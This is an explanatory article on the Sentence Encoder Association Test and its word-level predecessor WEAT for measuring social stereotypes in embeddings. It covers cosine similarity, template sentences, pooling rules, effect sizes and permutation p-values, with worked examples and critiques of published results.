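# The Sentence Embedding Association Test (SEAT) and the statistical significance of its results

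## Word embeddings and the association test that SEAT extends

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which many papers call the Sentence Embedding Association Test, is a statistical test for social stereotypes in encoders, language models that turn a word or sentence into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). For example, a tester gives an encoder short sentences that name men and women and others about careers and families, then calculates whether the vectors for men lie closer to the career vectors than the vectors for women do. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test and ran it on seven encoders, including BERT, which Google had released the year before. Researchers have since used SEAT to evaluate debiasing, which is any change to a model or its vectors meant to weaken a social association.

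Each run of SEAT produces an effect size, which measures how large the association is, and a p-value, which measures how often a random relabelling of the items would produce one at least as large. For BERT, and above all for debiased versions of BERT, the p-value is often too high for the result to be statistically significant. Whether a non-significant result is good news about the model depends on how the test works, and nearly all of SEAT's method comes from an older test for single words, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). May and colleagues describe WEAT as the special case of SEAT in which the sentence is one word long.

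### Words as vectors

A word embedding is a vector that represents a word. Embeddings build on an observation by linguists in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same words. The simplest embedding counts how often other words occur near a given word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, gives counts from Wikipedia. "Pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" occurs near it twice. For "digital" the counts are 5 and 1,670, and for "information" they are 5 and 3,325.

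With "pie" on one axis and "computer" on the other, each word becomes an arrow from the origin. The arrow for "cherry" runs almost along the pie axis, and the other two run almost along the computer axis. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. For "cherry" and "information", the top is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3,325 = 8,860 and the bottom is about 1,470,000, so the cosine is 0.006 and the vectors are nearly at a right angle. For "digital" and "information", the cosine is above 0.999, even though the arrow for "information" is about twice as long, because dividing by the lengths leaves only direction. Without this division, common words would look similar to everything because their vectors are long.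 The cosine runs from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

Embeddings used in practice rarely consist of raw counts. Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe learn much shorter vectors from a large body of text. These vectors typically have a few hundred entries, some of them negative and none with a clear meaning of its own. Cosine still measures how similar two vectors are. Two words that seldom appear side by side can have a high cosine if they appear near similar words, so the vectors can reflect a stereotype that no sentence in the text states.

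### The Implicit Association Test

WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published in 1998. A person sorts words one at a time by pressing one of two keys, and a computer times each response. In one round, one key is for flowers and pleasant words, and the other is for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and insects with pleasant words. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and the psychologists took the difference in speed as a measure of how strongly a person associates the two ideas. Other versions replace flowers and insects with names typical of two racial groups, or of men and women.

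Researchers have long disputed what IAT scores mean. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, found no good evidence that the tests measure implicit attitudes, or that they add anything of practical use to what people report about themselves. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared four such tests against 250 outcome measures and found that the IAT's average correlation with the outcomes was 0.079, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) had already defended similarly weak correlations, arguing that a small effect can matter to a society if it affects many people at once or the same person repeatedly. The two sides still disagree, and *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026), a joint project by researchers with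 opposing views, notes that meta-analyses still give differing estimates of how well such measures predict behaviour.

Only part of this dispute applies to WEAT. WEAT uses the IAT's word lists and its comparison of pairings, and the question of what a score predicts applies equally to both tests. Whether the test uncovers unconscious attitudes is not an issue for WEAT, because word vectors have no attitudes of that kind.

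### From reaction times to cosines

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced WEAT, which measures how close word vectors are instead of how quickly people sort words together. If people are quick to sort "tulip" with "pleasure", the vectors for those two words should have a high cosine. WEAT is calculated from existing word vectors, so it requires no participants or timing.

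A single pair of words would be a poor guide, since most words have several meanings and any one cosine similarity is noisy. For this reason, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used a small basket of words for each concept, as they explain in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the same work. They took every basket from the psychological study in question instead of composing their own, which left them little room to pick words that would give the answer they expected.

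The test needs four sets of words. The two target sets, X and Y, contain words for the things being compared and must be the same size. The two attribute sets, A and B, contain words for the ideas that the targets might be associated with. In the test of gender and careers, X contains eight male names, such as John, Paul and Mike, and Y contains eight female names, such as Amy, Joan and Lisa. A contains eight career words, such as "salary" and "office", and B contains eight family words, such as "wedding" and "parents". Some later papers swap the terms "target" and "attribute", so readers may need to check the word lists to see how a paper uses them.

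Every target word w then gets an association score, its mean cosine similarity to A minus its mean cosine similarity to B:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A positive score means that the word lies closer to A on average, and a negative score that it lies closer to B. An example with invented two-dimensional vectors, and only two words in each attribute set, fits in a small table of cosines:

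| | salary (1, 0) | office (4, 3) | wedding (0, 1) | parents (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John (12, 5) | 0.923 | 0.969 | 0.385 | 0.862 |
| Amy (8, 15) | 0.471 | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.988 |

John's mean cosine is 0.946 with the career words and 0.623 with the family words, so s(John, A, B) = 0.946 − 0.623 = 0.323. The same steps for Amy give 0.688 − 0.935 = −0.247. In this toy space, John is closer to the career words and Amy is closer to the family words.

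WEAT measures only the gap between the scores in X and the scores in Y. If Amy had scored +0.1, both names would lean towards career words, but the test would still register an association of men with careers because John's score is higher. The test uses the full set of scores to calculate an effect size, d, which expresses the gap in standard deviations, and a p-value, which it obtains by shuffling the targets between X and Y.

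### What the test found in GloVe

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe vectors that other researchers had trained and published. Training on a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) had produced a vector of 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct tokens. Caliskan's team chose ready-made vectors to avoid making decisions that might have influenced the result, and to test something engineers actually used.

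They chose IATs that concerned general social attitudes and used words instead of pictures. Eight of the ten tests copy an IAT. Tests 4 and 5 use names from a field experiment on hiring. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the table, sizes are the number of words in each target set and each attribute set, and p-values are rounded up.

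| Test | Target sets (X / Y) | Attribute sets (A / B) | Sizes | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25, 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25, 25 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 32, 25 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | The same groups, names from the hiring study | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16, 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
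| 5 | As in test 4 | Pleasant / unpleasant, shorter lists | 16, 8 | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |
| 6 | Male / female names | Career / family | 8, 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| 7 | Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 8, 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| 8 | Science / arts | Male / female terms | 8, 8 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |
| 9 | Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 6, 7 | 1.38 | 10⁻² |
| 10 | Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8, 8 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

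All ten effects are large and in the direction expected from the human studies. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, and the maximum possible in WEAT is 2.0. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also repeated the tests on word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and again found large, significant effects in every test. The tests are not fully independent, since tests 4 and 5 share their names and tests 7 and 8 share most of their arts words and gender terms. Even so, the agreement across two algorithms and two corpora makes a chance result very unlikely.

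Test 6 has the largest effect in the table, but its p-value is larger than those of tests 1 to 4. Test 6 has only eight names on each side, while test 1 has 25 flowers and 25 insects. A p-value in WEAT depends on the number of words the tester supplied as well as on how far apart the groups are, and a short word list limits how small it can get.

The effect size and p-value of a WEAT also mean something different from those of an IAT. An IAT's describe variation among people, whereas the "subjects" of a WEAT, as Caliskan and colleagues put it, are words. A table of word vectors merges the writing of a vast number of people and doesn't show how they differ from one another. The career IAT, with about 39,000 participants, gave a d of 0.72, and the corresponding WEAT on GloVe gave 1.81, but this doesn't mean that the vectors are more than twice as biased as the people.

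### What "bias" means in these tests

Caliskan and colleagues start from the neutral sense of "bias" in machine learning, which is any prior information that a system brings to a task. They call a bias "stereotyped" when it comes from parts of human culture that lead to harmful behaviour, and they reserve "prejudiced" for actions that someone takes on that basis. WEAT measures only bias in the neutral sense. In GloVe, the comparison of flowers with insects gave an effect size d of 1.50, as did the comparison of European American with African American names in test 4. Distinguishing a harmless preference from a racial stereotype requires knowledge of the society in which people use the words, which the effect size doesn't provide.

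An association can also accurately reflect real inequality. In a companion analysis, Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupation words by how strongly they were associated with female terms. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job in American labour statistics. Such a pattern is helpful to someone studying the labour market but dangerous in software that ranks job applicants, so whether it is a fault in the vectors depends on their use.

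Jurafsky and Martin distinguish allocational harm, which is an unfair distribution of something like jobs or credit, from representational harm, which is demeaning or dismissive treatment of a group. They count the racial associations in GloVe as representational harm, so on their view the vectors are objectionable before anyone builds anything with them. Harm to a particular person requires a further step. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give a plausible example, a program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. It would score a review that mentions an actor with a European American name higher than the same review with an African American name. This is an argument about a deliberately simple program, not a measurement of a working product. In what follows, "bias" means a measured association between vectors, and any claim that it harms people needs separate evidence.

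### One vector per word, or one per use

Everything so far assumes that each word has a single vector. GloVe and word2vec produce such static embeddings, in which "plant" has the same 300 numbers whether the text is about gardening or car manufacturing. Smith (2019), in *Contextual Word Representations*, illustrates the weakness of static embeddings with the verb "get", whose single vector has to cover the more than thirty senses listed in the dictionary database WordNet.

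ELMo, which appeared in 2018, and BERT, which followed it, compute contextual embeddings instead. They pass a stored vector for each word through a neural network together with the surrounding words, so each occurrence of a word gets its own vector. The botanical uses of "plant" should then gather in one region of the space and the industrial uses in another.

The difference is substantial. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much of the variation among a word's contextual vectors a single static vector could explain. The average was less than 5% in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 (an early text-generating model from OpenAI). Two uses of the same word still had a higher cosine similarity than two different words, so a contextual vector depends partly on the word it represents.

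Ethayarajh also found that in all three models the vectors are not spread evenly across directions. When vectors cluster together, even unrelated words can have a high cosine, so a raw cosine is hard to interpret. The association score partly corrects for this because it subtracts one mean cosine from another, which cancels any increase common to both. But BERT also has no single contextual vector for "John" or "salary" to put into the formula, a more basic problem that the subtraction does not solve. To run WEAT on such a model, the tester has to choose what text to put each word in and which of the resulting numbers to keep, and these choices can affect the result.

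## How SEAT builds its sentences and turns them into vectors

Because BERT has no fixed vector for a word, May and colleagues put every word on the WEAT lists into several short sentences that contain little else. The encoder turns each sentence into one vector, and these vectors replace the word vectors in the formula for the association score.

### From one name to eight sentences

Test 3 compares two groups of names on pleasant and unpleasant words. Its sentence version puts "Adam", one of the European American names, into eight templates, which are sentence frames with a slot for the word. Four of the resulting sentences put the name after "This is", "That is", "Here is" or "There is". Three others start with the name and continue with "is here", "is there" or "is a person", and the last is "The person's name is Adam".

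SEAT enters each of the eight resulting vectors for Adam into the target set X as a separate item with its own association score, instead of averaging them into one vector. The eight male names of test 6 therefore become 64 sentences, as do the eight female names, and the 32 names on each side of test 3 become 256. The permutation test shuffles sentences, not names, which affects the p-value because each set of 64 sentences contains only eight different names.

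SEAT also puts the attribute words into sentences, using templates that depend on the kind of word. A countable noun such as "caress" gets fourteen templates, eight in the singular ("This is a caress", "A caress is a thing") and six in the plural ("Those are caresses"). A noun like "freedom", which has no natural plural, gets only sentences such as "It is freedom". Adjectives in the tests of personality traits get three templates: "This is loud", "That is loud" and "They are loud". Verbs follow "will" or "can", as in "That can kill."

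These differences change the weight of each word. WEAT counts every attribute word equally in the mean cosine similarity, but SEAT averages over sentences, so a noun with fourteen sentences counts almost five times as much as an adjective with three. The pleasant list in test 3 contains both nouns ("miracle") and adjectives ("happy"), so the sentence version of the test gives its words unequal weight.

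### Why the templates are nearly empty

May and colleagues call their templates "semantically bleached", meaning that the frame should add little meaning to the word in the slot. The templates rely on words like "this", "there" and "they", which point to something without describing it. The aim is to measure what the encoder associates with the name itself. The vector for "Adam repaired the engine" would partly reflect engines, and any association with careers might come from the repair work rather than the name. Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad had used a similar design in 2018 to look for race and gender bias in software that rates the emotional tone of text.

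Bleaching works best for the comparison between X and Y, because male and female names go into the same eight frames. The attribute sets A and B are less well matched, since they can contain different proportions of nouns, adjectives and verbs. "This is Adam" has the same opening as "This is freedom" but not "They are loud", and two sentences may have a higher cosine similarity just because their frames match. If one attribute set has more sentences with a matching frame, subtracting one mean from the other doesn't fully cancel that extra similarity.

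To explain some odd results, May and colleagues suggested that the templates might carry more meaning for an encoder than they had intended, and that small differences in how often each template appears could blur the concepts. They did not test this explanation.

### The families of tests

May, Wang and colleagues list 46 tests in *sent bias*, their public repository of code and data. Nineteen use single words or short terms, nineteen put the same terms into bleached sentences, and eight use sentences with meaningful content. Later papers use the name SEAT-6 for the sentence version of WEAT test 6, and so on up to SEAT-10.

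Tests 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 also have a "b" version, which replaces given names with group terms or group terms with given names. SEAT-6 compares names such as John and Amy, while SEAT-6b compares terms such as "man" and "woman". Tests 7 and 8 originally used group terms, so SEAT-7b and SEAT-8b use names. These swaps are hard to make in WEAT when a group has no common one-word label, as with African Americans, but a sentence can contain a phrase of any length.

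May and colleagues added a test for the stereotype of the angry Black woman, which depicts Black women as loud, hostile and domineering. The target sets are 15 names typical of white women, such as Allison and Molly, and 15 typical of Black women, such as Aisha and Keisha. The attribute sets are 18 stereotyped traits, including "shrill" and "argumentative", and 18 roughly opposite traits, including "soft" and "compromising". The templates produce 120 sentences per target set and 54 per attribute set. Separate tests of race and gender could miss this stereotype because it contradicts common stereotypes of women.

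The "double bind" tests adapt an experiment that the psychologist Madeline Heilman and colleagues published in 2004. When a woman had clearly succeeded in a job stereotyped as male, people judged her less likable and more hostile than an equally successful man. When her success was unclear, they judged her less competent. SEAT has a separate test for each finding, in both bleached and unbleached versions. The unbleached sentences include the relevant situation, in this case a job in engineering.

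| Test | Example target sentences (X / Y) | Example attribute sentences (A / B) | Target sentences a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, bleached | "This is John." / "This is Amy." | "This is competent." / "This is incompetent." | 64 |
| Competent, unbleached | "John is an engineer." / "Amy is an engineer." | "The engineer is competent." / "The engineer is incompetent." | 8 |
| Likable, bleached | "This is John." / "This is Amy." | "This is agreeable." / "This is abrasive." | 64 |
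| Likable, unbleached | "John is an engineer with superior technical skills." / the same for Amy | "The engineer is agreeable." / "The engineer is abrasive." | 8 |

The bleached tests act as a control. If an encoder links women with incompetence only in the unbleached version, the engineering context probably contributes to the link. If the link also appears in the bleached version, it doesn't depend on that context. The two versions also differ in size, though, because an unbleached test has only one template for its names.

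Six further tests follow Heilman's experiment more closely. In the longest versions, each target item is a short passage about an assistant vice president of sales at an aircraft company, who is either awaiting a performance review or has just had an outstanding one. Shorter versions leave out the description of the company's products, or everything after the first sentence. The encoder receives the whole passage as a single sentence. The longer passages indicate gender through pronouns as well as the name, so these tests measure more than the effect of a name.

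The WEAT word lists came from existing studies, but the SEAT paper's first author found many of the opposites for the angry Black woman and double bind tests with an online thesaurus, without a fixed procedure. This is a weakness of the new lists. For example, "servile" and "indifferent" are both on the list of traits opposed to the stereotype, and neither is clearly a compliment.

The repository contains more than those 46 tests. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) took four religion tests from it for *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. Religion-1 compares six Christian terms, such as "church" and "priest", with six Islamic ones, such as "mosque" and "imam", using eight good and eight bad words. Religion-2 compares the same terms using 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. Religion-1b and Religion-2b replace the Islamic terms with Jewish ones, so "b" here refers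 to a different religion, not to given names. They also group the other tests by subject, with SEAT-6 to SEAT-8b for gender, and SEAT-3 to SEAT-5b plus two angry Black woman tests for race.

Other researchers have built tests by recombining the lists. For example, *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) compares how strongly European American men's names and African American women's names are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words.

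Adapting SEAT to another language takes more than translation. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis, 2020) left out the pronoun "zij" because it means both "she" and "they". *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (Caglidil, Ostendorff and Rehm, 2024) replaced the two groups of American names with Turkish and Kurdish ones. For German, *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023) used machine translations of the gender tests, which two native speakers then revised.

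### From a sentence to one vector

Cosine similarity compares two vectors of the same length, but many encoders produce one vector per token, so longer sentences yield more numbers. Pooling combines the token vectors into a single vector of fixed length. Suppose an encoder represents "This is Adam" with the vectors (2, 1) for "This", (4, 0) for "is" and (3, 5) for "Adam", ignoring the full stop. Taking the mean gives (3, 2), taking the largest value in each position gives (4, 5), and keeping only the last vector gives (3, 5). These results point in different directions, so the sentence's cosine similarity with "This is freedom" can depend on the pooling method.

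May and colleagues mostly followed the rule that each encoder's developers used. Three of the encoders in the table use recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. GPT and BERT are transformers, a design in which each token's vector draws directly on the vectors of other tokens.

| Encoder | How it processes a sentence | Pooling rule | Length of vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | Looks up a GloVe vector for each word | Mean | 300 |
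| InferSent | Recurrent network, both directions | Maximum | 4,096 |
| GenSen | Two recurrent networks joined together, both directions | Last state | 4,096 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | Averages vectors for words and word pairs, then applies a further network | None needed | 512 |
| ELMo | Two recurrent language models, one for each direction | Mean over words, then sum over layers | 1,024 |
| GPT | Transformer, left to right | Last token | 768 |
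| BERT (large, cased) | Transformer, context from both sides | [CLS] vector | 1,024 |

CBoW, the simplest encoder, averages the GloVe vectors for the words in a sentence. In the template used for "This is Adam", the words "this" and "is" contribute the same amount to every name's sentence, so the sentence vectors for different names usually lie closer together than the vectors for the names alone.

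BERT instead adds a special token, [CLS], before the first word, and its output at that position serves as the vector for the whole sentence. For "This is Adam", the tester keeps the 1,024 numbers at [CLS] and discards the vectors for the words, including the one for "Adam". The [CLS] vector reflects the name only to the extent that BERT's layers have passed information about it to that position. Some later work processes this vector further. For example, the SEAT evaluation in *MABEL* (2022), which presents a method for reducing gender bias, passes the [CLS] output through one more layer and then through tanh, a function that squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1.

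### Taking the vector of the inserted word

Tan and Celis kept the SEAT sentences but tested the vector for a single word instead of the whole sentence. For "This is Shanice", they used the encoder's output at "Shanice", which is still contextual because the encoder processes the full sentence. They argued that the surrounding words also affect a sentence vector and can hide a bias, and they found that the choice of vector affects which associations reach significance. The method has no equivalent for GloVe, whose vectors are static.

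With GPT and its successor GPT-2, the variant gives at most six different vectors for "Adam" from the eight templates. These models work from left to right, so the vector for a word cannot depend on anything after it. "Adam" comes first in "Adam is here", "Adam is there" and "Adam is a person", so its vector is identical in all three. BERT uses context from both sides, so all eight of its vectors can differ.

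BERT and GPT split words outside their vocabulary into smaller pieces, each with its own vector. Tan and Celis use the vector of the first piece. If a model splits both "Latonya" and "Latoya" after "La", the test uses the vector at "La" for both names, and the rest of the name affects that vector only through context. In GPT, where later pieces cannot affect the vector at "La", the two names would have identical vectors in every template. Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024), in *The BIAS Detection Framework*, provide software that can instead average the vectors of all the pieces, an option they credit to Pieter Delobelle and colleagues. Averaging uses the whole name, but a name split into four pieces is still treated differently from one kept whole. If the names of one group are rarer in the training text, the model is likely to split them more often, and the test results could reflect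 differences in spelling and frequency as well as meaning.

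## The test statistic, the effect size and the permutation p-value

Once every sentence has a vector, SEAT gives each target sentence an association score, as WEAT does for each target word. SEAT then computes the test statistic, effect size and p-value from these scores, in the same way for any encoder.

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. May and colleagues write it with the same letter s as the association score, but with all four sets in the brackets:

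$$s(X,Y,A,B)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(x_i,A,B)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(y_i,A,B)$$

Here n is the number of items in each target set, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the items themselves.

The effect size uses means instead of sums, and divides the gap by the standard deviation of the scores in both target sets together:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean score in }X-\text{mean score in }Y}{\text{standard deviation of all }2n\text{ scores}}$$

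The p-value comes from pooling the targets and splitting them at random into two new sets of equal size. If T is the observed value of the test statistic and Tᵢ is its value for a random split, p is the probability that Tᵢ is at least as large as T:

$$p=\Pr(T_i\ge T)$$

May and colleagues use ">" in their main text but "≥" in their software, and the choice can make a large difference when the sets are small.

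Meade and colleagues print a different denominator for d. They use the standard deviation of s(t, X, Y) over the items t in A and B, where s scores each attribute against the targets instead of each target against the attributes. This change would leave the numerator the same, because it only regroups the same four mean cosines, but it generally changes the denominator. The printed formula therefore gives the effect size of a different test, in which the targets and attributes are swapped. The original formula is the one to use for calculating d.

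### A test small enough to count by hand

Suppose a test of gender and careers has only three names on each side, with these invented association scores (positive for names closer to the career words).

| X | Score | Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.09 | Amy | 0.04 |
| Paul | 0.06 | Joan | −0.01 |
| Mike | 0.02 | Lisa | −0.05 |

The scores in X add up to 0.17 and those in Y to −0.02, so the test statistic is 0.19. The means are 0.057 and −0.007, a gap of 0.063, and the standard deviation of all six scores is 0.050. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation (before rounding) gives d = 1.26, a large effect by the usual convention.

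There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six names go into X. These form ten pairs, because either group of three in each split can be X.

| First trio | Second trio | Statistic if the first trio is X | Statistic if the second trio is X |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Paul, Amy | Mike, Joan, Lisa | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| John, Paul, Mike | Amy, Joan, Lisa | 0.19 (observed) | −0.19 |
| John, Mike, Amy | Paul, Joan, Lisa | 0.15 | −0.15 |
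| John, Paul, Joan | Mike, Amy, Lisa | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| John, Amy, Joan | Paul, Mike, Lisa | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| John, Paul, Lisa | Mike, Amy, Joan | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| John, Mike, Joan | Paul, Amy, Lisa | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| John, Amy, Lisa | Paul, Mike, Joan | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| John, Mike, Lisa | Paul, Amy, Joan | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| John, Joan, Lisa | Paul, Mike, Amy | −0.09 | 0.09 |

Two of the 20 statistics are at least 0.19: the observed one and the 0.23 from exchanging Mike and Amy. So p = 2/20 = 0.10, which is not significant at the common threshold of 0.05 despite the large d. As *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) points out, a large effect size does not guarantee greater statistical significance in a permutation test. With three names on each side, even a perfect separation of the men from the women would give p = 1/20 = 0.05. The d needed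 for significance depends on the number of items.

### The null hypothesis

Caliskan and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the two target sets do not differ in their relative similarity to the two attribute sets. They then describe a random permutation of the attribute words, but their formula splits the targets, as in the example above.

Counting splits to get a p-value assumes exchangeability, which means that if there is no association, the labels X and Y can be shuffled among the items without changing the distribution of the data. The observed labelling is then one of 20 equally likely ones, and a statistic near the top of the list is unlikely. Exchangeability would fail even with equal means if the men's scores were tightly bunched and the women's widely spread, although this has little effect on p when the sets are large and equal in size.

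Repeated names are a more serious problem for SEAT. Suppose each of the six names goes into eight templates, and the encoder gives all eight sentences for a name the same score. The test now has 24 items a side but no new information about men and women. The effect size rises slightly, from 1.26 to 1.37. The p-value falls from 0.10 to about one in a million (using a normal curve to approximate the shuffles), because nearly all the new splits separate sentences that share a name. Real encoders give the eight sentences somewhat different scores, so the distortion should be smaller. But two sentences about John probably have more similar scores than a sentence about John and one about Paul, and to the extent that they do, SEAT's p-values are too small. Shuffling the names while keeping each name's sentences together would avoid the problem.

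### What the p-value does not measure

The permutation test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, so its p-value can't be the probability that they are. A p-value of 0.10, for example, does not mean that the encoder has a 10% chance of being unbiased. The 2024 thesis *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* makes this mistake when it explains the permutation test in WEAT as "the probability that there is no difference between X and Y". Calculating that probability would require further assumptions, including how plausible an association was before the test.

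For the same reason, a high p-value is not evidence that an encoder is free of bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) describes WEAT as suited to confirming that a model contains a stereotype but unable to prove that it doesn't, and May and colleagues give a similar caution about SEAT. In the example, a tester with three names on each side could never get p below 0.05, whatever the encoder had learned.

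The p-value also does not measure the size of an association. Copying the sentences changed p by a factor of about 100,000 but left the gap between the mean scores unchanged. The effect size d measures that gap only relative to the spread of the scores. If every score in the example were a tenth as large, the gap would shrink from 0.063 to 0.0063, but d would still be 1.26 and p would still be 0.10, because the standard deviation and all 20 statistics would shrink by the same factor. A debiasing method that weakened every association score by 90% would therefore appear to have no effect if only d and p were reported. Reporting the raw gap in cosines as well would reveal the change.

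A confidence interval for d would also help, though SEAT's definition doesn't include one. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that people make fewer mistaken inferences from estimates with intervals than from significance tests, and are less inclined to declare an effect simply present or absent.

### The sign of d and the one-sided test

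Swapping the labels X and Y changes the statistic from 0.19 to −0.19. Because the sets are the same size, swapping the two halves of any equal split gives another equal split, so each value in the table appears with both signs and the distribution is symmetric about zero. At most half of the splits can match or exceed a positive statistic, and at least half must match or exceed a negative one, so p is at most 0.5 when d is positive and at least 0.5 when d is negative. Random error can push p slightly past these limits when software samples the splits instead of listing them all.

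Readers can use this to check published tables quickly. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, report SEAT results for their own debiased version of BERT. They give d = 0.72 with p = 0.63 on SEAT-8b, and d = −0.0189 with p = 0.04 on SEAT-7b, which they mark as significant. Neither pair is possible in the standard test with equal sets. Either some of the numbers are misprints or the test differed from the one they describe.

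The test is one-sided, so it counts only effects in the predicted direction. If the tester in the worked example had made the women's names X, the statistic would have been −0.19, and 19 of the 20 splits would have given a value at least as large, so p would have been 0.95. (The two p-values add up to slightly more than 1 because both counts include the observed split.) A p-value close to 1 therefore means that the observed labelling is extreme in the direction opposite to the prediction, because almost every shuffle gives a higher value. A labelling that looked like a typical shuffle would give a p-value near 0.5.

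Yarrabelly and colleagues also tested BERT after Sent-Debias, a method that estimates a gender component in the sentence vectors and subtracts it. On SEAT-6b, which compares male and female terms on career and family words, they report d = −0.434 and p = 0.997. With the target sets exchanged, p would be about 0.003. In this model, female terms are more closely associated with career words, relative to family words, than male terms are, and chance is a poor explanation. Yarrabelly and colleagues count this among the results that are "not statistically significant" and so can't show whether bias is present. That is correct for the stereotyped direction, but it leaves out the association in the reverse direction. The original BERT had d = 0.108 on this test, so the debiasing may have overcorrected.

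*Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) interprets a negative d with a one-sided p above 0.95 as an association that is significant once the targets are switched. A tester who applies this rule to every result is in effect running two tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, for a total of 10%. A two-sided test accounts for both directions by counting the splits whose statistic is at least as far from zero as the observed one, whether positive or negative. The worked example has four such splits (0.23, 0.19, −0.19 and −0.23), so the two-sided p is 0.20. For the Sent-Debias result it would be about 0.006, still well below 0.05.

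### Counting, sampling or fitting a curve

The number of equal splits grows very quickly with the number of items. There are 12,870 splits with eight items a side, 48,620 with nine and 184,756 with ten. SEAT-6 has 64 sentences a side and about 2.4 × 10³⁷ possible splits, so no computer could list them all.

Caliskan and colleagues shuffled the targets 100,000 times, fitted a normal distribution to the resulting statistics, and took the area under the curve beyond the observed value as p. This let them report values such as 10⁻⁸, which are far too small to find by counting 100,000 shuffles. Those values depend on the normal distribution still fitting far out in the tail, where few or no shuffled statistics fell.

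The fitted curve also links d to p directly. Under random equal splits, the difference between the two means has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √(2/n) times the standard deviation in the formula for d, where n is the number of items a side. So, approximately,

$$p\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(d\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. In WEAT test 7, with d = 1.06 and eight words a side, the formula gives 0.017, and Caliskan and colleagues reported 0.018. May and colleagues counted the splits for the same GloVe vectors and got 0.016, so the choice of method hardly mattered there. It matters more in the example with three names a side, where the normal curve gives 0.06 and counting gives 0.10.

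May and colleagues stopped using the normal distribution to calculate p-values because their data did not always fit it. Their software lists every split if there are 100,000 or fewer, which covers sets of up to nine items. For larger sets, it draws 99,999 random splits, counts how many match or exceed the observed statistic, adds one to the count and divides by 100,000. The smallest p-value this sampling can produce is 10⁻⁵, so a reported p of 10⁻⁵ can mean that no random split reached the observed value, and the true p may be far smaller.

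Adding one is justified because the observed labelling is itself one of the possible splits, so a full count always includes at least one success. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2010), calculate that software without the correction typically understates p by about 1/m, where m is the number of shuffles. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that, for shuffles drawn from distinct arrangements, the corrected formula gives the exact p-value. With 100,000 shuffles the correction is tiny, but without it a program can report a p of exactly zero.

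The rule for ties can matter much more. With a strict ">", the worked example has only one success, the 0.23, and p drops from 0.10 to 0.05. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, ran WEAT with a single word in each set to show how easy it is to manipulate. They found that "door" was more associated with "masculine" than "curtain" was, with p = 0.0, and called such results highly significant. But two targets allow only two splits, the observed one and its mirror image. A strict inequality leaves out the observed split, so any positive statistic gets p = 0. With "≥" the same result has p = 0.5, the lowest value two targets can produce, so its significance depends on the strict inequality.

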